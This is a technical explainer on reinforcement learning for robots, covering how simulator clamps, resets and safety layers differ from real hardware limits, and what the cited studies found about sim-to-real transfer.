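Many programs also reset the simulation after a fixed number of steps, often 1,000, so that the agent practises from varied starting points. Resetting is easy in simulation, but resetting a real robot by hand takes a lot of time and effort, so *Leave no Trace* (2017) trains a second policy to bring the robot back to its starting state.

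Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that it is a common mistake to treat such a time limit as a true end. If the real task has no deadline, the robot's future doesn't stop when the program runs out of steps. The learning method should therefore keep bootstrapping from the last state before the reset:

y = r if the task itself has ended,

y = r + γV(s′) otherwise, including when time runs out.

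The standing robot shows the size of the error. Its true value is 100. If the program treats the time limit as an end and the robot can't tell how much time is left, the target is 1 at the limit and 1 + 0.99V at every other step. With one time-out every T steps, the estimate settles at

V = 1/(1 − 0.99(1 − 1/T)),

which is about 91 for episodes of 1,000 steps and 67 for episodes of 200. The mistake is the reverse of the one in a hidden reset, where the program adds a future that the agent has not earned.

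Pardo and colleagues tested the correction on Hopper, a one-legged MuJoCo robot. With bootstrapping at the time limit, an agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours of simulated time. On a version of the task limited to 300 steps, they compared agents trained using PPO, a standard learning method, with and without the remaining time as an input. The agent with this input learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which the researchers call a "photo finish". This gained distance, and the episode ended before the fall could reduce its reward.

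The dive is correct if the goal is to get as far as possible in 300 steps, but it exploits the reset if the goal is to keep hopping. When the goal is to do as well as possible within a fixed time, Pardo and colleagues recommend telling the agent how much time remains. The same choice arises in *Reset Dependence Is Embodied*, which treats its 1,000-step limit as a true end. This suits a contest over 1,000 steps but would undervalue a body that could walk indefinitely.

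Pardo and colleagues extend their rule to any early stop that isn't part of the task. After a numerical failure, however, the last state may contain invalid numbers, which leaves no sensible V(s′) to add. The program can then discard the step or treat it as a true end. Discarding it is safer when the agent expects to lose points in future, because a true end would spare the agent those losses and so reward it for the crash.

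## Why does a real machine have no state clamp?

State clamps, collision corrections and resets all work because a simulator keeps its state in the computer's memory, where a program can replace any number. A real cart's controller, the program that sends its commands, can set its own record of the cart's position to zero, but that doesn't move the cart. To move it, the controller has to send a command to the motor or the brakes, and physics determines the next state.

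The nearest thing to a state clamp on a real machine is a safety layer, a component that changes or blocks unsafe actions before the machine carries them out. As before, f is the physics and P is the correction. A simulator with a clamp computes

s′ = P(f(s, a)).

With a safety layer, the correction comes first and the physics second. The layer replaces the policy's action a with a′, the closest action for which it predicts that f(s, a′) will be safe, and the machine then moves to

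s′ = f(s, a′).

A simulator can always clamp a state, because every number has a nearest allowed value. A safety layer on a real machine can only choose among commands that the motor and brakes can carry out, and in some states all of those commands lead to unsafe ones.

A speed limit shows the difference. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, train teams of robots with a safety layer that turns the speed limit into a limit on acceleration:

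u ≤ (v_max − v)/Δt,

where u is the acceleration, v is the current speed in a given direction and Δt is the time between commands. In their simulations v_max is 2 metres per second, Δt is 0.05 seconds, and the robots can speed up or brake at up to 6 m/s² (metres per second, every second). A robot moving at 1.9 metres per second may therefore accelerate at no more than 2 m/s².

Suppose a push has raised the robot's speed to 2.5 metres per second. The formula gives a braking rate of 10 m/s², which the robot can't reach. Braking as hard as it can, the robot slows to 2.2 metres per second in the first step and to 2 in the next. A velocity cap would have set its speed to 2 at once.

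### Why a safety layer has to act early

Suppose a vehicle is heading for a wall at v = 10 m/s and can brake at b = 5 m/s². It needs v²/2b = 100/10 = 10 metres to stop, so a safety layer has to start braking 10 metres before the wall. A position clamp acts at the wall and works equally well at any speed.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Speed at the wall if braking starts 2 m away |
|---|---|---|
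| 2 m/s | 0.4 m | Stops in time |
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 2.2 m/s |
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 8.9 m/s |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 19.5 m/s |

Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a margin that is more than enough at 2 metres per second is much too small at 20.

When the vehicle is 5 metres from the wall and moving at 10 metres per second, it hasn't touched anything, but no command can prevent the crash. The safety layer therefore has to keep the vehicle within a smaller set of states,

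K = {(d, v): d ≥ v²/2b},

where d is the distance to the wall. This set is control-invariant, which means that from every state in it, at least one available action keeps the system in it. Here that action is full braking. Over a short time dt, full braking reduces both d and v²/2b by v·dt, so a vehicle that starts inside K is still inside K when it comes to rest.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), a survey of methods that offer hard guarantees, defines safety in much the same way. An action is provably safe only if every state it could lead to is safe and offers a further provably safe action. A system that starts in a state with such an action can then stay safe by taking a provably safe action at each step, but the guarantee does not cover a system that starts anywhere else. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues,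 2017) uses the example of a car driving towards a cliff. The controller has to slow the car long before the edge, when nothing abnormal has happened yet.

Real controllers also act at intervals. If the vehicle's safety layer checks ten times a second, it must predict where the vehicle will be at the next check. A coasting vehicle covers a metre in that time, so the layer must intervene at 11 metres instead of 10. If the policy commands full throttle, the vehicle also gains speed before the next check, so the layer must intervene at about 12 metres.

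The layer's prediction can also be wrong because, unlike a position clamp, the layer relies on assumptions about the floor. Suppose a wet floor reduces the braking to 3 m/s². A layer that assumes 5 m/s² and starts to brake 10 metres from the wall lets the vehicle hit it at about 6.3 m/s. To be safe on the wet floor, it would have to start braking nearly 17 metres away, which wastes time whenever the floor is dry. Krasowski and colleagues accept this drawback because their guarantees require a model that covers everything the real system might do. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) explains that the safety layer keeps acting outside the conditions its designers assumed, but nothing guarantees the result.

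Stopping is also not safe for every machine. A drone that stops its propellers falls, and a two-legged robot in mid-stride may need several more steps before it can stand still. For such machines K still exists, but no formula as short as v²/2b describes it. Other people and vehicles can also cause a collision that no action of the machine could avoid. According to Krasowski and colleagues, designers often settle for a weaker standard that doesn't count unavoidable collisions caused by others.

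### How safety layers correct an action

Alshiekh and colleagues call their version a shield. The designer writes the safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, such as "whenever a valve is opened, it stays open for at least three seconds". A program then combines the rules with a simplified model of the environment and treats the result as a game. In each round the environment moves and the system responds. The system wins if it never enters an unsafe state.

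The program finds all the states from which the system can win no matter what the environment does. This winning region is a control-invariant set for the simplified model. The shield can be placed before the agent to give it a list of safe actions, or after the agent to replace an action only when it would take the system out of the winning region.

Because the program solves the game in advance, the shield has little to compute while the machine runs. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates the model automatically and computes the shield once, before training. Its examples are small grid worlds, including one with a slippery cliff above lava. The method suits small worlds because, according to Krasowski and colleagues, the advance computation grows exponentially with the number of states.

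Robots that move continuously need another approach. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, add a layer to the policy that predicts a single number, such as the distance to a wall or the temperature in a data centre, one step ahead. They approximate its next value as c + g·a, where c is the current value and g measures how strongly each part of the action a affects it. A small neural network learns g from 1,000 episodes of random actions. If the limit is C, the closest action that respects it is

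a′ = a − λg, with λ = max(0, (g·a + c − C)/(g·g)).

For example, suppose a ball is at 0.85, the limit is 0.9, and the action sets the ball's velocity for the next tenth of a second, so g is 0.1. The policy outputs a velocity of 1, which would take the ball to 0.95. The formula gives λ = 0.05/0.01 = 5 and a′ = 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which takes the ball exactly to 0.9.

This closed form assumes that only one limit matters at a time. When several do, the layer applies the correction for the limit with the largest λ. This simplification keeps the layer to a few lines of code.

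Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four MuJoCo tasks, two where the agent set a ball's velocity and two where it controlled a spaceship's thrust. They trained ten agents per task, and none of the agents with the safety layer broke a limit. Agents that instead lost reward for going near the walls kept breaking the limits, however wide the penalty zone was. The layer also sped up learning, and in the spaceship tasks only the agents with the layer learned to reach their target.

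This result depended on safety margins. The ball had to stay between 0 and 1, but the layer used limits of 0.1 and 0.9. The spaceship's corridor was 1 unit wide, and the layer began correcting 0.05 units from each wall. Dalal and colleagues say they added these margins because of inertia. Their formula does not limit the action itself, so it can produce an action that is impossible to carry out.

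Suppose the vehicle from the braking example is 0.4 metres from its limit at 10 metres per second, with commands every 0.05 seconds. Coasting until the next command would take it 0.1 metres past the limit. An acceleration of a changes the next position by only 0.05² × a = 0.0025a, so the formula gives a braking command of 40 m/s², eight times what the brakes can deliver. Zero violations in four simulated tasks is good evidence that the margins were wide enough for those speeds, but not that one-step correction is safe in general. Krasowski and colleagues therefore class the method as giving probabilistic rather than hard guarantees. Dalal and colleagues mention that industrial systems often have a cautious backup controller that takes over in an emergency.

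A control barrier function deals with the need to act early more directly. It assigns each state a safety margin h, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

so the margin may shrink only in proportion to what remains. With α equal to 1 per second, a robot 2 metres from an obstacle may approach at up to 2 metres per second, and at 1 metre it must have slowed to 1. For robots whose speed the controller sets directly, Gadipudi and colleagues show that a permitted command always exists as long as the robot starts with a positive margin. For robots with inertia this fails. A robot coasting towards an obstacle may have no acceleration available that satisfies the condition, so their layer accepts a violation and makes it as small as it can.

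Krasowski and colleagues sort the methods into three families. Suppose the vehicle is 10.8 metres from the wall, moving towards it at 10 metres per second, and is checked every tenth of a second. Only braking at about 1 to 5 m/s² keeps it in K, but the policy outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s².

| Family | What happens to the vehicle |
|---|---|
| Projection | It brakes at 1 m/s², the closest safe value |
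| Replacement by a random safe action | It brakes at a random rate between 1 and 5 m/s² |
| Replacement by a fallback controller | It might brake fully, at 5 m/s² |
| Masking | The policy can choose only among rates between 1 and 5 m/s² |

Dalal and colleagues' formula is a projection with a learned constraint, and a shield that lists the safe actions is a form of masking. Projection is the most similar to a state clamp, since both pick the nearest allowed value, but projection picks among actions rather than states. Krasowski and colleagues tested methods on a pendulum and a quadrotor (a drone with four propellers), and every method kept the system safe, as expected from the proofs when the model is right. Replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms, but two simple tasks aren't enough to rank the methods for other machines.

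### Policies that depend on their safety layer

A policy can come to depend on a safety layer, just as the capped cart's policy depended on the speed cap. Suppose the vehicle starts from rest 20 metres from the wall and earns reward for getting there quickly without a crash. With the layer, a policy that always holds full throttle earns the maximum reward. The vehicle accelerates for 10 metres, reaches 10 metres per second, and the layer brakes it to a stop at the wall. Without the layer, the same policy hits the wall at about 14 metres per second.

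Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, attribute training's failure to correct this to action aliasing. When the layer is braking fully, every request the policy could make produces the same braking, the same next state and the same reward. The agent's estimate of an action's value is then the same for all unsafe requests, so its gradient doesn't push the policy toward safer ones. In section 2, requesting more energy than the battery held had the same effect on the correctly rewarded agent. Markgraf and colleagues describe the outcome as an unsafe policy in a safeguarded environment. The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the distance between the requested action and the corrected one, typically w‖a − a′‖², where w is a weight the designer chooses.

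In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) measured the dependence with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. They trained policies with and without a safety layer based on a control barrier function, and with and without a reward term that penalises unsafe requests. They tested each policy in 1,000 random environments.

| Training | Success with the layer | Success without it |
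|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, no layer | Not tested | 51.4% |
| Layer only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Layer and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

A policy that trained with only the layer did worse on its own than one that had never had a layer, presumably because it had learned to leave the obstacles to the layer, while the other policy had run into some. The safety reward removed most of this dependence. With the reward, training with the layer raised unaided success by less than one percentage point, which could easily be chance. When Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's motion, the gap was larger, at 91.7% with the layer in training and 87.6% without it. The layer also prevented collisions during training, which these figures don't include.

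Gadipudi and colleagues found an even stronger dependence in teams of robots. They trained three robots to cross an area with four obstacles, using a common learning method called soft actor-critic, and then removed the layer. At least one robot collided with something in 98.3% of 300 test episodes, although all the robots reached their goals. A second method, which learns only from the corrected actions the robots carried out, reduced this to 8.0%. With 16 robots, both methods led to a collision in every episode.

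The remaining collisions had a different cause from action aliasing. The layer had kept the robots out of near-collisions throughout training, so the policy had never learned what to do in one. Gadipudi and colleagues generated such situations artificially, recorded the layer's output in each, and trained the policy to imitate it. This eliminated collisions in the three-robot case and, combined with learning from corrected actions, reduced them to 7.0% of episodes with 16 robots. They also flew small drones without any layer, and in 17 of 18 flights every drone reached its goal without contact. Finally, they prove a bound on how far the trained policy can cut into its safety margin. For robots with inertia, the bound includes an error term that can use up most of that margin at the time step they chose, so they rely on experiments for those robots.

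The two studies differ on how much a safety reward helps. Gadipudi and colleagues ran the CBF-RL method on their own tasks. One robot with inertia collided in at most 4% of episodes, but with three there were collisions in 23% to 67%. They used a different learning algorithm from Yang and colleagues, which may explain part of the difference. Together, the results suggest that a safety reward can be enough for one robot among fixed obstacles but may not be for several robots that have to avoid each other.

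To measure the danger directly, *Learn With Imagination* (2023) tracks the violations that would have occurred without the layer and constrains the policy to avoid them. *HULK* (2026), which trains humanoid robots for forceful tasks, uses a layer and a safety reward in training and removes both afterwards. It states that the resulting policy doesn't inherit the layer's theoretical guarantee. The textbook-style overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that a policy may come to rely on a layer present in training.

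A simpler solution is to keep the layer. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same layer in training and on deployment and calls this critical, because the policy learns to work with the layer and avoid unnecessary corrections. If that layer finds no action it can certify as safe, it hands over to a learned fallback policy. In *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), training with the layer also improved the performance of the combined system. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a sufficiently permissive layer doesn't limit what a policy can achieve.

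A policy's dependence on a safety layer is manageable because engineers can install the layer on the robot along with the policy. They can't install a state clamp, so a policy that relied on one in training has to work without it on the real machine.

### Hardware limits work through forces

Real machines have devices that keep a quantity within a range, such as the end stops on a sliding part, the speed governor on a lorry, the current limiter on a motor and the emergency stop on a factory robot. A designer might reasonably represent each of these in a simulator with a single line of code that limits the same quantity, but the real device has to act through forces or voltages, which takes time, moves energy somewhere and can break things.

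An end stop is the closest real equivalent to a position clamp. Suppose a 10-kilogram cart runs into a rubber buffer that can compress by 1 centimetre. At 2 metres per second, the buffer stops the cart in about 10 milliseconds with an average force of 2,000 newtons and absorbs 20 joules. At 10 metres per second, it would need an average of 50,000 newtons to absorb 500 joules in the same distance, and either the buffer or the cart would probably break. A position clamp that sets the velocity to zero leaves the cart in the same state in both cases. The buffer also pushes the cart back, and if it returns a quarter of the energy, the cart rebounds at half its original speed.

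A speed governor usually limits the engine's power, so it can keep the engine from accelerating a lorry further but can't slow the lorry down. On a downhill slope, something else has to brake. A one-tonne vehicle that holds 10 metres per second on a 10% slope turns about 10 kilowatts into heat, in the brakes or elsewhere, and brakes lose their grip if they overheat. A simulator's velocity cap removes energy at the same rate without heating anything.

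A current limiter is mostly a form of action clipping. An electric motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, so the limiter restricts the torque, while physics still determines the motor's position and speed. The current is also part of the motor's state, and the limiter can't overwrite that either. It lowers the voltage, and the current then falls over a few milliseconds because the motor's windings resist sudden changes in current.

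A state clamp on the current in a real motor winding would have to change that current instantly. A winding with inductance L produces a voltage equal to L times the rate of change of the current. With an inductance of 1 millihenry, cutting 10 amperes to zero in a millionth of a second would produce 10,000 volts, enough to destroy ordinary motor electronics. Engineers therefore give the current another path, such as through a diode, so that it falls more slowly.

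An emergency stop cuts the power to the motors and often applies brakes. A robot arm whose hand is moving at 2 metres per second and takes 0.3 seconds to stop moves another 30 centimetres, far enough to hit someone. An arm without brakes may sag under its own weight. Unlike a simulator's reset, the stop leaves the machine where it came to rest, and a person has to move it back and deal with anything it dropped or damaged.

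### Which simulator bounds are fair models

A bound is a fair model if the real hardware, given the same state and command, would end the time step in nearly the same state. The reward must also penalize any harmful effects on the hardware during the step, such as heat, wear or damage. Both conditions must hold in the states that the trained policy visits, which may differ from those the designer expected.

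| Simulator bound | Hardware counterpart | When it is a fair model |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on a command | Torque or current limit | If the value matches the motor at each speed |
| Battery charge between empty and full | The battery itself | If the reward counts only the energy delivered |
| Soft joint limit | End stop with a buffer | If its stiffness and damping match, and hard impacts cost reward |
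| Position bound that zeroes the velocity | Rigid end stop | Only at speeds too low for damage or a noticeable rebound |
| Velocity cap | Governor, or a motor's top speed | Only while nothing but the motor speeds the machine up |
| Collision correction | Contact forces | Only if it returns no more energy than went in |
| Reset or relocation | A person who picks the machine up | Only if the agent gains nothing from it |

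The first two bounds are the safest, because the hardware has the same limits whatever the machine is doing. The position bound is realistic only for slow motion. With the buffer, the simulated cart stops in about the right time even at 2 metres per second, since the real cart also stops within about one 10-millisecond step, but the simulation leaves out the impact and the bounce. An agent that learns to brake by hitting the bound will therefore look sensible in a simulator that records only positions.

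A velocity cap needs the most care, because even one that matches the motor can fail on a slope, as the cart's cap did. PhysX's default spin limit protects the physics engine's calculations, so a designer who keeps it has no reason to expect it to match a particular motor.

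## How much do clamps widen the gap between simulation and reality?

The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance when a policy trained in simulation runs on a physical system. No published study seems to isolate the share of this gap that comes from clamps. Theory gives an upper limit for a single policy. The closest experiments on robots concern a related setting, the motor's torque limit. In one, a crude limit reduced a fast robot's top speed by about a tenth. At moderate speeds, other modelling errors probably matter more than clamps.

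### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose engineers compare a simulator with a real machine in 1,000 ordinary situations and the two agree in 999. In the remaining one, a velocity cap slows the simulated machine without the policy having to brake. A policy that moves at random rarely reaches the cap, so its simulated score is about right. But if this slowing earns reward, a trained policy may spend a fifth of its time at the cap, where the simulator is wrong, even though the simulator is still 99.9% accurate on the engineers' test.

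Training pushes a policy only toward simulator errors that raise its reward. If a simulator scores one behaviour 30 points too high and an equally good one 30 points too low, its average error is zero, but the policy will learn the behaviour that scores too high.

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, argue that designers should minimise the largest error that any policy could exploit. Their simulators were learned from data by a neural network and had no programmed clamps. On a pendulum task, their method raised the average prediction error from 0.055 to 0.076 but cut the error in the regions where the motion is most sensitive from 0.178 to 0.081. On four other tasks, it reduced both errors.

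In a separate test, Dann and colleagues trained policies entirely inside learned simulators and scored them in MuJoCo, which stood in for reality. Policies trained in a conventionally fitted simulator failed on three of four tasks, while those trained in a simulator fitted with the new objective came close to the best possible score on all four. The two kinds of simulator also learned from differently collected data, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new objective.

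### A limit on the error

Suppose the simulator and the real machine differ only where a clamp acts, and every reward lies between 0 and R_max. Run the same policy in both, with the same starting state and the same random numbers. The two runs are identical up to the first step at which the clamp acts, step τ. After that they may be in different states. At worst, one run then earns R_max at every step and the other earns nothing, a difference worth R_max/(1 − γ). Discounted back to the start, this gives

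|V_sim − V_real| ≤ E[γ^(τ+1)] · R_max/(1 − γ),

where V_sim and V_real are the policy's expected discounted rewards in simulation and in reality. A run that never reaches the clamp adds nothing to the difference.

Let p be the fraction of its discounted time that the policy spends at the clamp:

p = (1 − γ) · E[Σ γ^t c_t],

where c_t is 1 if the clamp acts at step t and 0 otherwise. The first clamped step alone contributes (1 − γ)γ^τ, so E[γ^τ] is at most p/(1 − γ). Substituting this gives

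|V_sim − V_real| ≤ γ · R_max · p/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the highest possible score is 100. If p is 0.001, the two scores differ by at most 9.9. If p is 0.2, the formula gives a limit of 1,980, which is uninformative because scores between 0 and 100 can't differ by more than 100. The formula stops being useful once p reaches about 0.01.

The error can reach the bound. Suppose a robot on a table earns 1 point per step, and in one run out of ten it walks over the edge on its first step. The simulator's position limit puts it back on the table, and it never goes near the edge again. The real robot falls and earns nothing more. Here p is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and the real robot's average score is 9.9 points lower than the simulated one's.

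This bound is a variant of the simulation lemma, a standard result on how errors in a model affect its predictions of reward. The usual lemma depends on the largest error in any state. A clamp that changes the next state at all counts as the largest possible error, so the lemma gives 9,900 for the robot on the table, however rarely it reaches the edge. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain that the lemma overstates errors because it can count the same mistake many times over. If the clamp acts with probability δ at every step, their exact formula for the largest possible error is

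1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)),

again with R_max = 1. This is 9.0 for δ = 0.001, close to the simple bound, and 95 for δ = 0.2. So a policy that spends a fifth of its time at a clamp really could lose almost everything on the real machine.

It usually won't, because both formulas assume that a single clamped step can turn the best possible future into the worst. Most clamps change the state only slightly. Dann and colleagues prove a bound that takes the size of the error into account. For a clamp, it becomes

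|V_sim − V_real| ≤ γ · L · c · p/(1 − γ),

where c is the average size of the correction and L is the most that the expected reward can change per unit of change in the state. The speed cap on the cart in section 2 removed 0.02 metres per second at each clamped step. If a difference of 1 metre per second is worth at most 5 points, then even with p = 0.2 the scores differ by at most about 2 points. This doesn't help near the edge of a table, where a millimetre can decide whether the robot falls and L is therefore enormous.

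The argument works with the time spent at the clamp in either run, so engineers can measure p in simulation by counting clamped steps. As with the q × R limit in section 2, they have to do this after training, and the result covers only the trained policy. Lobel and Parr show that the loss from training in the wrong model is at most the sum of two errors, one for the trained policy and one for the policy that would have been best in reality. The second error arises, for example, when a simulator caps speed below what the real motor can reach. The trained policy may transfer perfectly, but the robot will never learn to run as fast as it could.

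The bound also assumes that the simulator is accurate everywhere else, which is never true for a real robot. It applies only to reward, so it doesn't cover damage that the reward leaves out, such as a broken gear.

### Moving policies between physics engines

Researchers can study simulator errors without a robot by training a policy in one physics engine and testing it in another. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?*, did this for five tasks. Each task had two or three versions, which used MuJoCo, Bullet, ODE or, for one task, Gym's own hand-written equations. For each learning method and task version, they trained 100 agents with different random seeds and tested each agent 100 times.

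The table gives average scores for the balancing tasks. The maximum is 200 for the two single-pole tasks, cart-pole and inverted pendulum.

| Task and learning method | Trained in | Score there | Moved to | Score after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, PPO | Gym | 193 | ODE | 76 |
| Cart-pole, PPO | ODE | 195 | Gym | 118 |
| Cart-pole, PPO | Gym | 193 | Bullet | 18 |
| Cart-pole, PPO | Bullet | 195 | Gym | 26 |
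| Inverted pendulum, TD3 | MuJoCo | 199 | Bullet | 112 |
| Inverted pendulum, TD3 | Bullet | 182 | MuJoCo | 2 |
| Double pendulum, PPO | MuJoCo | 1,709 | Bullet | 1,141 |
| Double pendulum, PPO | Bullet | 1,855 | MuJoCo | 95 |

Agents lost a large part of their score whenever they were moved to another engine, and policies transferred much better from MuJoCo to Bullet than from Bullet to MuJoCo. The researchers conclude that MuJoCo is the best engine to transfer from. But part of the asymmetry may arise because Bullet's version of a task is easier. With a third learning method, DDPG, agents trained on the inverted pendulum in MuJoCo averaged 17 points there and 105 in Bullet, where they had not trained.

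The other two tasks are harder to interpret. The half-cheetah agents scored below zero even in the engine they trained in, so they had no running skill to transfer. In the Ant task, the Bullet version fills most of the agent's observation with dummy values, so agents trained on it never learned to use the information MuJoCo provides.

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro suggest that the engines implement the dynamics differently, but they didn't test which difference mattered. Clamps are an unlikely cause in the balancing tasks, because keeping a pole upright rarely requires going near a speed cap or a joint limit. The experiment is better evidence that policies can depend on ordinary details of an engine than that clamps affect transfer. It is also six years old, and the researchers didn't tune the learning methods or use any technique to make the policies more robust.

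### Motor limits on fast robots

On a fast robot, the motors' limits usually matter most. A spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes the battery. The faster it turns, the less voltage remains to drive current through it, and the less torque it can produce. Engineers call this limit the torque-speed envelope. A simulator that caps torque at the same value at every speed lets the policy use more torque at high speeds than the real motor can produce.

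Limiting torque is action clipping, not state clamping. But a misplaced torque limit distorts training in the same way as a bad clamp, and researchers have tested torque limits more carefully than state clamps.

The best such test comes from Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling*, who trained a 36.5-kilogram four-legged robot called BlackPanther2 to sprint. Their motor model requires that

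(NωLi)² + (Ri + Nωψ)² ≤ V²,

where ω is the motor's speed, i is the current that produces torque, V is the available voltage, and N, L, R and ψ are constants of the motor (the number of magnetic pole pairs, the inductance, the resistance and the strength of the magnets). Simpler models leave out the first term, which is small at low speed but takes up part of the voltage when the motor turns fast under load.

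Tao and colleagues trained policies with different motor limits in one simulator, then tested them in MuJoCo with realistic limits. They also compared training with target speeds close to the robot's current speed to training with target speeds chosen at random from the whole range.

| Motor limit in training | Speed commands in training | Top speed in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | Near the current speed | 12.4 m/s |
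| Model without the first term | Near the current speed | 11.7 m/s |
| Same torque at every speed | Near the current speed | 11.0 m/s |
| Full model | Random | 11.0 m/s |
| Same torque at every speed | Random | 9.4 m/s |

Replacing the full model with a constant torque limit reduced the robot's speed by 1.4 metres per second, or 11%, and made its body pitch and roll more. The researchers explain that the policy exploits torques that the hardware can't deliver, so when the limit is realistic, it runs short of power and starts to rock back and forth. Choosing the commands badly slowed the robot just as much.

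This experiment isolates the motor limit well, but the comparison was in simulation, and the researchers report only one top speed for each version. They report hardware results only for the policy trained with the full model, which reached 11.65 metres per second outdoors (94% of its simulated speed) and 13.2 metres per second on a treadmill.

A comparison with other running robots also suggests that motor limits matter. According to figures that Tao and colleagues collected, a robot called Hound kept 91% of its simulated top speed outdoors (5.9 of 6.5 metres per second), while two other projects kept 68% and 61%. Hound's designers had also made the torque limit depend on motor speed. The comparison is weak evidence, because the robots, surfaces and tests all differed.

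Humanoid robots have similar problems. *OmniXtreme* (2026) attributes a significant sim-to-real gap in very dynamic movements to torque limits that ignore speed, and it replaces them with a limit that shrinks as the joint turns faster. *Booster Lab* (2026) uses simpler, fixed limits. It measures the torque-speed curve of each motor in the Booster T1 robot and sets the limits at the torque and speed where the torque starts to fall. For the knee, these are 60 newton-metres and 12.57 radians per second, or two turns per second.

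Fixed limits like these should keep the policy from commanding more than the motor can deliver, but a real motor can exceed the speed limit when it produces less torque. The effect also depends on how the simulator enforces that limit. If it overwrites the joint's velocity, then when a hard landing bends the knee faster than 12.57 radians per second, the simulator slows the joint without any torque from the motor, and the policy may learn to land too hard. If the simulator only stops the motor from pushing at that speed, the leg has to absorb the landing, as on the real robot.

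### Three outcomes on hardware

A behaviour that depends on a simulator's limit can fail immediately on the real machine, work but damage it, or still work because the hardware has a similar limit.

A policy that exploits a clamp fails at once on a real machine if it needs the clamp's correction to complete the task. The cart that learned to brake only from 2 metres per second would overshoot its mark on the first run. Documented transfer failures rarely have such a clear cause. *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues, 2023) describes two with no evident link to a clamp. The researchers trained small humanoid robots in MuJoCo to play one-against-one football. Some agents learned to lean forward as they walked, which made them faster in simulation but often made the real robot fall on its face, so the researchers added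 a reward for staying upright. They also tried letting the policy control the motor current directly, and transfer failed completely.

The clearest case of damage comes from the same project. The robots learned energetic walks and kicks that worked on hardware but put so much stress on the knees that the gears broke. Haarnoja and colleagues added a penalty for knee torque above 5 newton-metres, after which the gears rarely broke. A stricter limit on the motor wouldn't have solved the problem, because the simulated motor could produce at most 4.1 newton-metres and the excess came from feet hitting the ground or the ball. MuJoCo calculated these forces, but the simulated gears couldn't break, and the forces didn't reduce the agent's reward until the researchers added the penalty.

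Damage is harder to catch than immediate failure, because the first trials on the robot may go well. The hip joints also loosened over time, and the robots needed regular maintenance.

Learned behaviour transfers to the real robot when the simulator has the same limits. A four-legged robot called ANYmal can't run faster than about 3 metres per second because its battery delivers at most 32 amperes, according to *Towards bridging the gap* (2025). Including this limit in the simulator makes the policy slower, but the policy loses no performance when transferred to the robot. Similarly, the football robots' software restricts the joint angles that the policy can request, for instance to between −0.2 and 2.2 radians for the left knee, both in simulation and on the real robot.

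Tuning other simulator settings can partly make up for a missing limit. *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025) compares two policies for Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, as it accelerates to 4 metres per second. Neither simulator included the limits on how the robot distributes electrical power, so the real robot swung its legs too slowly under both policies. The policy trained with other settings tuned to match the robot coped much better than the baseline.

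A learned behaviour can even stop working on the real robot during a single session. Haarnoja and colleagues simulated ideal motors that always produce the torque the controller requests. The torque of the real motors depends on the battery's charge, so the behaviour worked for only 5 to 10 minutes before the robot needed recharging.

### Why many policies transfer well

Simulators with soft joint limits, collision corrections and automatic resets have produced many policies that work on real robots. The football robots transferred well once the researchers had adjusted the training:

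| Skill | In simulation | On the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Getting up and scoring | 35 of 50 attempts | 29 of 50 attempts |
| Walking speed | 0.51 m/s | 0.57 m/s |
| Turning speed | 3.19 rad/s | 2.85 rad/s |
| Time to get up | 0.73 s | 0.93 s |
| Kicking speed | 2.12 m/s | 2.02 m/s |

The difference in scoring could easily be due to chance, and the real robot walked slightly faster than the simulated one. The policy therefore can't have relied much on a clamp for any of these skills.

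One reason is that designers often penalise the behaviour that leads to a clamp. Tao and colleagues subtract reward when a joint exceeds its permitted range or accelerates hard, and when commands change abruptly. In the football project, a filter also smoothed the commands, making each one 80% of the previous command plus 20% of what the policy requested. If a policy switched between full forward and full reverse at every step, the command would move by only a ninth of its range. The filter therefore prevents most of the rapid twitching that Sims's swimmers exploited, and this carries over to hardware because the real robot uses the same filter.

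Randomised training also makes narrow tricks unreliable. The football agents trained with varying floor friction, up to half a kilogram of extra weight on a 3.5-kilogram robot, delays of 10 to 50 milliseconds and a random push every 1 to 3 seconds. A trick that needs exact timing will often fail under these conditions, so training is less likely to reinforce it. Relying on a speed cap takes no precision, however, and would still earn reward if every version of the simulator had the same cap.

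Agents trained without the randomisation and pushes fell every step or two on the real robot. The researchers removed both together, so the result doesn't separate their effects. But it suggests that most of the gap on this robot came from ordinary uncertainty about friction, weight and timing, because varying these wouldn't have helped much if the main problem had been a clamp that stayed the same. *Towards bridging the gap* reports that policies trained without a model of the motors can fail even at low speeds, where the robot is probably far from most of its limits.

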